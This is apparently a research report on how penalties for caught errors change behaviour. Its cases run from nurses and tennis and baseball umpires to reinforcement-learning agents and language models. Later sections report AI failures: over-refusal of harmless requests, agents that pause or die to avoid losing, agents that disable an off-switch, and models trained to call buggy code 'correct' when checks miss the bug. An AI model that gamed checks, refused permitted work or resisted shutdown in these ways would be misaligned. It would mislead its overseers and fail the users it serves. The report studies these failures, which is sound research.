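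This uncertainty weakens the promise of protection, because a nurse has to decide whether to report an error before knowing how reviewers will judge it. If reviewers have a one in four chance of wrongly calling an honest error reckless, and the penalty for recklessness is 40, the average penalty for reporting an honest error is 10. The nurse in the earlier example would therefore still keep quiet. Los Angeles police officers faced much the same problem when they feared that investigators would punish an honest mistake.

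The other objection is that a just culture can shield poor work. Somebody who makes ten honest errors a month may be bad at the job, and removing the penalty also removes a reason to take care. Some evidence supports this worry. Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological safety and patient safety*, cite research on nurses suggesting that high psychological safety (confidence that one can speak candidly) could harm performance on routine tasks. ASRS deals with the problem by withholding its waiver in cases of incompetence and from anyone with a recent violation.

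A hospital can also look for patterns without punishing single mistakes. Even expert readers of mammograms miss something in 10 to 15% of cases, so one missed tumour is little evidence of a radiologist's skill. When Kim Adcock became radiology chief at the health insurer and hospital group Kaiser Permanente in Colorado, he used years of patient records to show each reader whether their error rate was within the normal range. He then let readers review the images they had misread. This worked without readers having to report their own errors, because the tumours they missed eventually showed up in the records.

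### Bonuses for low injury counts

Some employers pay workers a bonus if nobody records an injury for a month or a quarter. This works like a penalty for detected errors, because a worker who reports an injury loses the bonus. A team bonus is harsher because colleagues lose it too. If each member of a crew of 50 stands to get $200, reporting a sprained wrist costs the crew $10,000, so the injured worker may well treat it at home and not report it.

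A bonus could also make workers more careful. But Montgomery and colleagues cite a warning from earlier research that a low count of recorded injuries may reflect low reporting. They add that less serious problems are more likely to go unreported, because stricter protocols usually apply to severe injuries. If a bonus makes work safer, recorded sprains and broken bones should both fall, but if it mainly discourages reporting, the drop should be mostly in sprains. An employer who looks only at the total could easily mistake underreporting for improved safety, because minor injuries make up most of the count in many workplaces.

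### Does less blame make patients safer?

Recent evidence that less blame helps staff is stronger than the evidence that it helps patients. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of health workers who had been involved in an incident. Staff in just and non-punitive workplaces generally suffered less distress and career damage. But only five studies measured wider safety outcomes, and none followed staff over time to see whether they reported more incidents or spoke up more. In a survey described in *Changes in Nursing Practice Among Clinical Nurses*, nurses in more just workplaces also made fewer defensive changes to their practice after an incident, so a just culture may reduce nursing's version of defensive medicine.

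Montgomery and colleagues looked for studies that compared psychological safety with objective measures of patient safety, and found only nine. Five reported a significant relationship, but the results conflict, and the reviewers drew no clear conclusion. In two of those five, teams with more psychological safety reported fewer errors, the reverse of Edmondson's finding. Those teams may have learned from their mistakes, but a count of reported errors can't show whether they did. Infections are harder to leave unrecorded, and a study of nurses found no significant link between psychological safety and infections from catheters.

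*Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* is more optimistic. It cites research linking fewer adverse events to a stronger safety culture, and lower death rates to an approach to just culture that emphasizes repairing harm. These are correlations, and good management might explain both a hospital's good culture and its low mortality.

Experiments could separate these explanations, but the recent ones mostly measure reporting. Badran and colleagues trained 70 head nurses at a Cairo hospital in just culture and surveyed 400 staff nurses before and afterwards. The nurses' average score for staying silent fell from 31.8 to 19.7, on a scale from 9 to 45, and their scores for reporting errors rose. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure harm to patients. The nurses may also have given the answers they thought their newly trained managers wanted.

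*Adverse drug reaction reporting with the Med Safety app in Uganda*, a randomised trial, found that health workers with access to a reporting app filed 1.73 times as many reports of drug reactions as those without it. Reports of non-serious reactions nearly doubled, while reports of serious ones rose by 22%, which could have been chance. The app made reporting easier but did nothing about blame, so the trial didn't test just culture. It does show that total reports can rise sharply with little sign of an increase in reports of serious reactions.

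Reports also can't prevent harm unless somebody acts on them. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites an earlier study in which only 3% of reported incidents led to written advice on how to avoid a repeat. Seferian and colleagues designed their SAFE Loop to fix this. Nurses on a ward choose one type of drug error and report it for three months, then the safety team investigates the causes and tells the nurses what will change. Their pilot showed that a ward could do this, and a trial randomizing 20 nursing units was still under way in June 2025.

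Counting error reports won't show whether patients benefit. A programme that turned the punitive unit in the example above into the open one would double the number of recorded errors while halving the number of actual errors.

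## Tennis and baseball officials under machine review

In top-level tennis, researchers can count all the umpires' mistakes, even undisputed ones, because cameras record where every ball lands. Hospitals can only estimate how many drug errors their staff left unreported. Some tournaments had the cameras before players could challenge calls, so researchers can compare true error rates with and without the threat of a public correction. Umpires also have to judge every ball that lands near their line, so they can't avoid the hard calls.

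### How Hawk-Eye review works

The review system, Hawk-Eye, reconstructs the ball's path using 6 to 10 cameras. Its average error is 3.6 mm, about a twentieth of the ball's width. The men's professional tour first used it to review calls in March 2006. A player could challenge a call, and a large screen then showed the players, umpires and crowd where the ball had landed. Players had two or three challenges per set and lost one only if the umpire was right.

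In tennis, a wrong "out" call is much more awkward to correct than a wrong "in" call. Correcting a wrong "in" call usually settles the point, but a wrong "out" call has already stopped play, and nobody can know how the rally would have ended. The umpire then has to decide whether to replay the point or award it to the challenger, and either decision can anger the players and the crowd.

This gives umpires a reason to call doubtful balls in. The threshold rule for abstention applies here too, if λ is the umpire's penalty for a wrong "out" call divided by the penalty for a wrong "in" call. The umpire should call a ball out only if the chance that it was out is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is one half if the penalties are equal, and two thirds if the penalty for a wrong "out" call is twice as large. A change in penalties can therefore change an umpire's calls even if the umpire sees the ball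 as well as before.

### More wrong "in" calls and fewer wrong "out" calls

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, studied 698 men's singles matches, 109 of them played before machine review was introduced. In a version dated November 2026, they estimate how the share of wrong calls changed at different distances from the line, adjusting for ball speed, the score, and the round and level of the tournament.

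| Where the ball landed | Change in wrong calls (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Out by up to 20 mm | +8.6 | −0.1 to +16.3 |
| In by up to 20 mm | −4.1 | −11.4 to +4.0 |
| In by 20 to 40 mm | −7.7 | −13.6 to −1.3 |

Without review, umpires mistakenly called "in" about 25% of the balls that were out by up to 20 mm, so these mistakes rose by roughly a third with review. The first two intervals in the table include zero, but the contrast between the two sides of the line is clearer. The change just outside the line exceeds the average change in the two bands inside it by 14.5 points, a gap that would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The share of all balls within 20 mm of the line that umpires called "in" was 42.8% without review and 49.0% with it.

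The Hawk-Eye records show where the ball landed but not what the umpire called, so the researchers had to infer the calls. If a player hit a ball out and still won the point, for instance, the umpire must have called it in. They used separate records of challenges to recover the calls that Hawk-Eye had reversed. Video showed that they had matched 136 of 144 challenges to the right point in the match.

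A more serious weakness is that the matches without review come from only seven tournaments, nearly all of them earlier than the rest, so some other change in officiating could have shifted the calls. A leading official said to the researchers that nobody had told umpires to call more balls in and that their training had stayed the same. But when the researchers compared only tournaments observed both with and without review, the 14.5-point gap shrank to 10.2 and could have been due to chance.

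Changes within matches are better evidence that umpires were reacting to being corrected. After Hawk-Eye reversed a call, umpires became more likely to make the opposite call on later close balls. Almog and colleagues compared these shifts with what followed challenges the umpire won, and found an extra shift of 11.5 points towards "in" after a reversed "out" call and 6.7 points towards "out" after a reversed "in" call. The second estimate is less certain, and the difference between the two could easily be chance. Players also choose which calls to challenge, so this isn't an experiment.

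### Did umpires become more accurate?

Within 100 mm of the line, umpires' error rate was 1.1 percentage points (about 8%) lower with review, but the difference is not statistically significant. The first version of the paper, from January 2024, gave the same figure and concluded that umpires had become more accurate. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024) repeated that conclusion for a wider audience. The later version of the paper no longer treats the estimate as clear evidence of an improvement.

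The average also combines different results for serves and other shots. The mistake rate on other shots fell by 2.3 percentage points, from about 13.6%. The rate on serves did not change overall, because umpires did better on balls 20 to 100 mm from the line but worse on those within 20 mm, where the mistake rate rose by 7.3 percentage points, from 31.9%.

Kellogg Insight reports a possible explanation. Umpires know when a serve is coming and roughly where it will land, so they were already concentrating hard and could add little more attention. When they became more reluctant to call close serves out, they mostly traded one kind of mistake for another, and made more in total. On other shots they could still pay closer attention, and review may have led them to do so. But nobody measured the umpires' attention, and the researchers caution that their separate estimates don't prove a difference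 between serves and other shots.

The rise in mistakes on the closest serves counts against one innocent explanation for the shift, that Hawk-Eye's corrections taught umpires to see the ball more accurately. Before review, umpires called too many close balls out, possibly because people tend to misjudge where a fast-moving object lands. If the corrections had reduced that misjudgment, calls on close serves should have improved.

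### When review is worth its price

Umpires may change their calls once a tournament adopts a review system. Almog and colleagues show how misleading it can then be to use past mistakes to estimate how many the system would correct. The table gives the number of mistakes per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line, without statistical adjustment.

| Per 100 close calls | Wrong "in" calls | Wrong "out" calls |
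|---|---|---|
| Without review | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| With review, before corrections | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Corrected after a challenge | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Left uncorrected | 4.1 | 4.9 |

Review cut wrong final calls from 13.9 to 9.0 per 100 close calls. Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight that "final decisions are way better", and these figures support that. But about 1.4 of the 4.9 avoided mistakes come from better initial calls, an improvement that wasn't statistically significant after adjustment.

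If the umpires had kept calling as before, the same rates of correction would have removed only 3.7 mistakes. The researchers assume that Hawk-Eye costs $50,000 per court for a week with 625 close calls, or $80 per call. If all mistakes are equally harmful and corrections cost nothing, Hawk-Eye would pay for itself with unchanged umpires when a mistake costs the tournament at least $2,174, compared with $1,645 with the umpires' actual calls.

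The comparison reverses when a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as costly as a wrong "out" call. At ten times, a wrong "out" call must cost at least $386 for Hawk-Eye to pay for itself if umpires' behavior is assumed unchanged, but at least $435 given their actual calls. A tournament that puts the cost at $400 would buy the system on the first calculation and reject it on the second. A fourfold difference may be far-fetched in tennis, but in medicine or criminal justice one kind of mistake can easily be several times as bad as the other.

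If correcting a mistake costs as much as leaving it alone, Hawk-Eye's only benefit is that umpires make fewer mistakes. It would then pay for itself only if each mistake cost about $5,650.

### Baseball's ball-strike challenges

In baseball, when the batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind home plate calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area above the plate, and a ball if it didn't. Strikes help the fielding team and balls help the batting team. In 2026 Major League Baseball began letting the batter, pitcher or catcher challenge these calls, and a camera system makes the final ruling. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps a challenge if it succeeds.

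Blum (2026), in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, reports that the automated ball-strike system (ABS) overturned 54% of challenged calls in its first season, and that catchers succeeded far more often than batters. Players mostly challenge calls they think are wrong, so the 54% is not the umpires' overall error rate. To find that rate, researchers also need data on the pitches nobody challenged.

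Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, used 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to August 2026. They separate where an umpire draws the edge of the zone from how consistently the umpire applies it. If a pitch is *d* inches inside a fixed reference edge, then in the simplest form of their model

$$\Pr(\text{strike}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d+\alpha)/\sigma}}$$

A positive *α* means the umpire's zone extends *α* inches past the reference at that edge, so a stricter umpire has a lower *α*. A small *σ* means calls switch sharply from ball to strike as pitches cross the umpire's edge. An umpire who locates pitches more precisely has a lower *σ*.

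In 2026 the strike zone that umpires called shrank towards the machine's by more than the trend since 2015 predicted on every edge except the top. The consistency of their calls only continued its earlier trend. Among four-seam fastballs within three inches of an edge, umpires called strikes on 25% of those outside the zone, down from an average of 42% in 2015–2025. They called balls on about 15% of those inside the zone, the same as before. Across six types of pitch, the rate of wrongly called strikes fell by 33 to 50%, while the rate of wrongly called balls changed significantly only for changeups, rising from 13.3% to 18.1%.

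A smaller strike zone should by itself produce more wrong ball calls. Umpires had been getting more consistent for years, which may have offset this effect for the other pitches. So baseball umpires mostly reduced wrong strike calls without making more wrong ball calls, a better result than on the closest tennis serves.

The league also changed the official definition of the strike zone in the same season. Lee and colleagues try to adjust for this, but all the umpires got the new zone and the challenge system together. Umpires would have moved towards the machine's zone whether they dreaded being overturned or wanted to apply the new rule, so the season's totals can't show which motive mattered.

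The response to individual rulings looks more like the tennis result. After the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire's zone grew at that edge for the rest of the game, compared with games in which the system upheld the call. After it changed a strike to a ball, the zone seemed to shrink, though this could be chance. The other edges hardly moved. Neither adjustment was detectable by the umpire's next game, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect.

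Challenges also coincided with less favouritism. Umpires had tended to give batters with several All-Star selections a smaller strike zone, which makes hitting easier, and that advantage narrowed in 2026. Umpires still called a larger zone with three balls and no strikes than with two strikes and no balls.

### Which mistake was likelier to be caught?

Tennis umpires moved towards calling balls "in", although players were more likely to get a wrong "in" call corrected. Challenges corrected 33.8% of wrong "in" calls and 21.6% of wrong "out" calls, perhaps because the player who loses by a wrong "in" call is usually standing nearer the ball. Umpires who only wanted fewer reversals would therefore have moved towards "out". On a ball that is equally likely to be in or out, "in" is the safer call only if having an "out" call reversed is at least 1.6 times as unpleasant as having an "in" call reversed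 (33.8 ÷ 21.6). The dispute over replaying the point could well make it that unpleasant.

The tennis case therefore differs from substitution. The umpires couldn't choose which balls to judge, so they shifted toward the type of mistake that was more likely to be detected but carried a smaller penalty. A wrong "in" call also lets play continue, which makes it closer to an error of omission, like a Los Angeles officer's decision to drive past a suspect.

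The evidence from baseball is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues found that when a call was wrong by one to three inches, fielding teams challenged 31 to 65% of pitches wrongly called balls, while batting teams challenged only 19 to 30% of pitches wrongly called strikes. An umpire trying to avoid reversals should therefore call a strike zone slightly larger than the machine's. Umpires still favoured strikes on close pitches in 2026, but they had favoured them much more before anybody could challenge a call, so this isn't evidence that they were avoiding reversals.

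The tennis explanation would have been easy to test by changing the remedy for a wrong "out" call. If the rules had always required a replay, umpires would have had no ruling to defend. They should have become more willing to call close balls out, even though players would have been just as likely to catch their mistakes.

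## When a penalty changes what a reinforcement learning agent does

A reinforcement learning agent's best policy depends only on the reward and the environment, so we can show mathematically which additions to the reward, such as penalties, could change that policy. A penalty's effect on an umpire is harder to isolate because eyesight, training and pride also affect close calls.

### Bonuses that an agent can collect forever

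Reward shaping means adding rewards or penalties to a task to guide learning. It helps when the task's own reward is rare. An agent rewarded only at a distant goal may never get there by chance, so the designer might also reward progress along the way.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. The agent used Sarsa(λ), an algorithm that revises its estimates of how good each action is as it acts. In the first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, 20 to 50 metres in radius, gaining reward on the way out and losing none on the way back.

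Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, traced well-known failures in reward shaping to added rewards or penalties that lack a particular form. Klassen (2016) gives a small example in slides on their paper. A bicycle moves along a row of places, losing 1 point for each step and earning 100 for reaching the goal at the end. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. The bicycle then gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and after enough repetitions it has earned more than the 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every step back, going forward and back loses 2, as it did before the bonus.

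### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem applies the same bookkeeping to any task. The designer gives each state, meaning a full description of the agent's situation, a number Φ called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, the designer adds this to its reward:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. The theorem is that a policy is best with these additions if and only if it is best without them, even if the potentials are badly chosen.

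The reason becomes clear if one adds up the terms over an episode of *T* steps, discounting each by its delay:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out. The starting potential Φ(*s*₀) is the same whatever the agent does next. If the final term doesn't depend on the agent's choices either, the additions shift every policy's total by the same amount and can't change how the policies rank.

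*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) sets out when potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the task never ends, the final potential term shrinks to zero as long as the discount factor γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the task ends, designers usually set the potential of every final state to zero, since otherwise the agent might gain by choosing one ending over another. Klassen adds that when γ is 1, every policy must also be certain to reach the end eventually.

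By the theorem's converse, any other addition to the reward can change the best policy in some environment, unless it only rescales the whole reward. Such an addition may be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to know something about that task to be sure.

Potential-based additions can still make learning much faster. In one of Ng, Harada and Russell's tests, an agent had to cross a grid, and the potential was the negative of the estimated number of steps left. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner receiving such additions makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potentials as its initial value estimates. A potential therefore works like a hint that experience can correct, while an ordinary penalty stays in the objective however much the agent learns.

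### Fines for caught errors

Suppose an agent loses *P* in reward each time a reviewer catches an error. Without discounting, its total penalty over an episode is *P* times the number of caught errors. That total depends on which tasks the agent chooses and how well it does them, so the penalty can change how policies rank by return.

A potential-based penalty would have to be refunded. The potential would fall by *P* when the reviewer caught the error, but it must be zero when the episode ends, so the agent would get *P* back by then (with interest, if γ is below 1). It would be like a garage docking a mechanic $50 for every returned car and repaying it all in December.

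In an invented example, a coding agent has three options. It can fix a bug for a reward of 10, write a design memo for a reward of 6, or do nothing. It gets 20% of the bug fixes wrong, and automated tests catch every mistake. It gets 40% of the memos wrong, and reviewers catch only a tenth of those mistakes. Every error does 30 units of harm to the company, whether or not anyone catches it.

| Penalty per caught error | Fix a bug | Write a memo | Do nothing | Best policy for the agent | Real value to the company |
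|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | Fix a bug | 4 |
| 20 | 6 | 5.2 | 0 | Fix a bug | 4 |
| 30 | 4 | 4.8 | 0 | Write a memo | −6 |
| 100 | −10 | 2 | 0 | Write a memo | −6 |
| 160 | −22 | −0.4 | 0 | Do nothing | 0 |

The best policy switches from fixing bugs to writing memos at a penalty of 25, and from memos to idling at 150. The checkable task pays more here, unlike in the comparison at the start of the report, so a small penalty does no harm. Penalties between 25 and 150 are the worst for the company, because they move the agent to memos, the only option that loses money. Adding a potential-based term to the reward could not cause either switch. With a starting potential of 7, for example, the payoffs in the first row would become 3, −1 and −7, and fixing bugs would still be best.

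If the original reward ignores the harm from errors, the best policy ought to change, so designers should not limit themselves to potential-based additions. Penalizing the agent 30 for every error, caught or not, makes its payoffs equal to the company's: 4 for a bug fix, −6 for a memo and 0 for idling. The agent then fixes bugs, and if no bugs were left it would rightly do nothing. Applying the same penalty only to caught errors leads it to choose memos instead. Dividing the penalty by the detection probability would correct this, making it 300 for a caught error in a memo and leaving it at 30 for one in a bug fix.

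The table also assumes fixed error rates, so it leaves out any gain from extra care. But an agent that is still learning can give up on a task too early. Suppose it starts out getting 60% of both tasks wrong, and the penalty is 20. Fixing a bug is worth −2 and writing a memo 4.8. If the agent stops trying bugs, it never gets the practice that would have raised the value of fixing them to 6. Real agents can respond to early difficulty in a similar way. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, cite an agent that deliberately died in a video game before it reached a level where points were at first harder to score.

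### The program that paused Tetris

Perhaps the best-known program that avoided losing by refusing to continue relied on search rather than training. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a pair of programs for playing old Nintendo games. The first examines a recording of a person playing and finds numbers in the console's memory that tend to rise, such as the score or the level. The second tries out sequences of button presses on a software copy of the console and chooses the ones that raise those numbers most. This search doesn't produce a policy that could play the next game.

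The program played Tetris badly. It dropped pieces almost anywhere, probably because each piece earned a few points, and it never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

Nobody had set a penalty for losing. Pausing was useful in another game, Bubble Bobble, where Murphy suggests a paused screen looked like modest progress because some numbers in memory kept rising, including one that tracked the music. With the character on its last life, the program paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, until the search found a promising sequence of moves, then resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy was reluctant to ban the pause button, which the program had picked up from recordings in which a person used it to get through the menus. A ban would have stopped the useful pauses as well as the one in Tetris.

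### Penalties for side effects

An agent that earns reward only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. Designers can't list everything it mustn't break, so some researchers have proposed a general penalty for changing the environment. A formula calculates the penalty, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the damage. However, such a penalty can make doing nothing the best policy.

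Turner and colleagues call their method attainable utility preservation. It gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and charges it for changing how well it could still achieve them:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

*R* is the reward for the main task, and λ is the weight of the penalty. *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is how much reward the agent could go on to earn from extra goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The penalty for doing nothing is therefore always zero.

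In most of Turner's test worlds, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can't achieve any extra goals after that, so the fraction equals 1 and the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ, or 0.33 at the standard setting of λ = 0.67. When λ is above 1, the net reward for finishing is negative, so the agent never finishes. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove a similar result for a more general penalty. Under mild conditions, the agent always picks the designated safe action, which may be to do nothing, once the penalty's weight is high enough. They use this as a guarantee of safety, but warn that too much caution paralyses the agent.

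Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a heavy penalty and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This approach is sensible if inaction is safe, but the designer still has to notice when side effects begin.

The penalty also depends on the baseline the designer compares the world with. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) examine three baselines in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*.

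| Baseline | The penalty compares the world with | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How it was when the agent began | The agent stops other people from changing things |
| Inaction | How it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | How it would be if the agent had skipped its latest action | The penalty misses delayed damage unless it looks ahead |

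They tested these in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer while the agent heads for a goal elsewhere. With the starting-state baseline, two of the three types of penalty led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because the world could never return to its original state once the customer ate it. In another world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt and break. With the inaction baseline, several versions of the penalty led the agent to lift the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back, since the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

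Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent this kind of reversal. It penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it, so putting the vase back does not reduce the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues extended it to count delayed damage by simulating what would happen if the agent then stopped acting. Their version avoided both problems. However, they tried eight penalty weights in each world and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. A designer working outside a test world would rarely have such a measure.

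The two methods also differ in what they penalize. Krakovna's main measure, relative reachability, penalizes the agent for making other states harder to reach. Turner's penalizes any change in what the agent could achieve, including increases. This matters when somebody is about to switch the agent off, because disabling the switch increases what the agent can achieve. In Krakovna's tests with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for decreases disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change did not. But penalizing increases also discourages useful work, which makes inaction more attractive.

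Inaction isn't always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. If the penalty is measured against that crash, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

### Language models that refuse harmless requests

A language model can nearly always refuse a request. If developers penalize harmful answers but not needless refusals, refusing is the safest response to any doubtful request. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) notes that stronger safety training can make models refuse harmless requests as well. Researchers measure this with tests such as XSTest and OR-Bench, which contain harmless questions with alarming words. Tests that contain only harmful requests can't detect the problem, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

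Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, studied how the wording of training examples affects refusals. They took language models with no instruction-following training and trained them on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests with suitable responses. In the standard version, each response to a harmful request began with a refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gave a reason. Other versions kept only the refusal or only the reason. The table shows the share of harmless requests (from XSTest) and harmful requests (from MaliciousInstruct) that two of the models then answered.

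| Response to harmful requests in training | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Mistral-7B, harmless | Mistral-7B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and reason | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Refusal only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

With the standard responses, Llama refused or only partly answered about six in ten harmless requests. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it apologized and said it could not provide information that might cause harm. The version trained only on reasons gave instructions.

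Kim and Kim describe the reason-only models as comparable in safety to the standard ones. This seems right, based on four tests that included attempts to trick the models into harmful answers. The average rate of harmful answers was 20% with reasons only and 21% with the standard responses for Llama, and 15% and 16% for Mistral. But Mistral answered none of the MaliciousInstruct requests after standard training and 8% of them after training on reasons that named the act, so the extra helpfulness came with more harmful answers on that test.

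The refusal rates are weak evidence about the products people use. The models tested are far smaller and older than the leading ones of 2026 and had very little training of this kind, and XSTest uses questions chosen to sound dangerous.

A penalty did not cause these refusals either. Kim and Kim used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so the training involved no reward. They argue that stock refusals teach a model to react to superficial features of a request. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give a similar explanation in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*: harmful training requests also contain harmless phrases, and the model learns to refuse in response to either the harmful content or the harmless phrases. They propose a fine-tuning method that takes these phrases into account.

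A model that refused only to avoid a penalty should refuse most often when a request might really be dangerous. Poor generalization better explains why a model would refuse a harmless question about a balloon, and a smaller penalty might not prevent that refusal. Kim and Kim rewrote the responses to 256 harmful requests, which doubled the share of harmless XSTest questions that Llama answered.

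## Language models choosing between a checked and an unchecked answer

A language model that reviews a program can report that it is buggy or correct. If the model reports a bug and names an input on which the program fails, anyone can check the claim by running the program on that input. A report that the program is correct is much harder to check, because a program can pass every available test and still contain a bug. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that many automatic checks are one-sided in this way. Failing such a check is good evidence that an answer is wrong, but passing it only means that the check found no error.

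If the reward is based on tests, a model will therefore be rewarded for answering "correct" whenever the tests miss the bug. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov tested what language models learn from such a reward. Whether a model learned to call buggy programs correct depended mostly on the size of the reward for proving a bug and how often the model could prove one.

### Code, logic and arithmetic

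The code task uses short Python functions, each with a description of what it should do. Half of them work. The researchers made the other half by changing one detail of a working function, such as turning *n* − 1 into *n* − 2 in a formula for the *n*th term of an arithmetic progression. If the model answers "buggy", it must give one call to the function as a counterexample. For the progression function, it could ask for the fifth term when the first term is 1 and the step is 2. The checker gets 9 from the original and 7 from the altered version, so it accepts the counterexample.

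The model receives a reward of *r* for an accepted counterexample and nothing for a rejected one. It receives *b*, set at 0.3, for answering "correct" on any program, including the buggy ones. The researchers had hidden tests that would have caught every altered function, but they did not use them to compute the reward, so that each buggy program would represent one whose bug the tests would miss.

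In the logic task, the model gets some facts, some rules for deriving new facts, and a goal, and must decide whether the goal follows. To support a "yes", it writes a proof. To support a "no", it lists every fact that follows, to show that the goal isn't among them. A program can check both, but a "yes" without a valid proof still gets a reward of 0.6, so that the task has the same gap as the code task. A valid proof gets 1, a valid list gets *r*, and an invalid list gets 0.

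In the arithmetic task, the model solves school word problems and may answer "I don't know". An answer key catches every mistake, so the safe reply is to abstain rather than make an unchecked claim.

The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the code and logic models on worked examples until the models were fairly good at the task. After this training, one of the code models, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, correctly classified 66% of buggy programs and 80% of working ones, and 73.5% of its counterexamples for buggy programs were valid.

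The training method was GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model answered each question eight times, and training then made the answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely and those below it less likely.

### The break-even point

Let *p* be the share of the model's counterexamples that the checker accepts. On a buggy program, "correct" pays *b* for certain, and a counterexample pays *pr* on average. If *k* of the *n* answers in a group say "correct", the group's average pay is (*kb* + (*n* − *k*)*pr*)/*n*. Subtracting this average from each answer's expected pay gives

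$$\begin{aligned}
\text{unchecked verdict:}&\quad \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b-pr)\\
\text{checked verdict:}&\quad \frac{k}{n}\,(pr-b)
\end{aligned}$$

So in every group that contains both verdicts, training favours the checked one exactly when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

This is Chow's rule for abstention, except that the safe option is a false claim rather than an abstention. If the model answers "correct" all eight times, every answer gets the same reward and training changes nothing. A model that has stopped offering counterexamples may therefore never start again.

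When a counterexample is rejected, the model loses the *r* it would otherwise have earned, so the reward penalizes detected errors for one verdict but not the other. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't try a larger penalty, but their general formula predicts its effect. If each rejected counterexample also subtracted *φ* from the reward, the model would keep choosing the checked verdict only if *pr* − (1 − *p*)*φ* were greater than *b*. With *r* at 0.51, the coder's counterexamples earn 0.375 on average, more than the 0.3 for answering "correct". A penalty of 0.3 for each rejected counterexample would lower that average to 0.295, and "correct" would then earn more.

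The researchers tested the break-even point in seven conditions. They measured honesty as the share of buggy programs the model called buggy, or the share of puzzles whose correct answer was "no" that it answered "no". In arithmetic, they used the share of problems it answered. A run counted as collapsed if honesty ended at 20% or less, and as surviving if it ended at 60% or more. "Extra training" in the table means an earlier phase of reinforcement learning in which only valid proofs and lists earned any reward.

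| Condition | *p* before the run | Nearest *pr*/*b* at which every run collapsed | Nearest *pr*/*b* at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, proofs two levels deep | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, proofs three levels deep | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.77 | none collapsed | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
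| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Arithmetic | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse, which is impressive for such a simple formula with nothing fitted to the results. But the code runs only show that the break-even point lies between 0.95 and 2, and most figures in the last two columns are based on a single run.

### One reward, two outcomes

Two versions of the model for the harder logic puzzles had the same reward, with *r* at 0.83 and *b* at 0.6 (a ratio of about 1.39), but differed in how often they could produce a valid list.

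| | Without extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate *p* | 0.66 | 0.77 |
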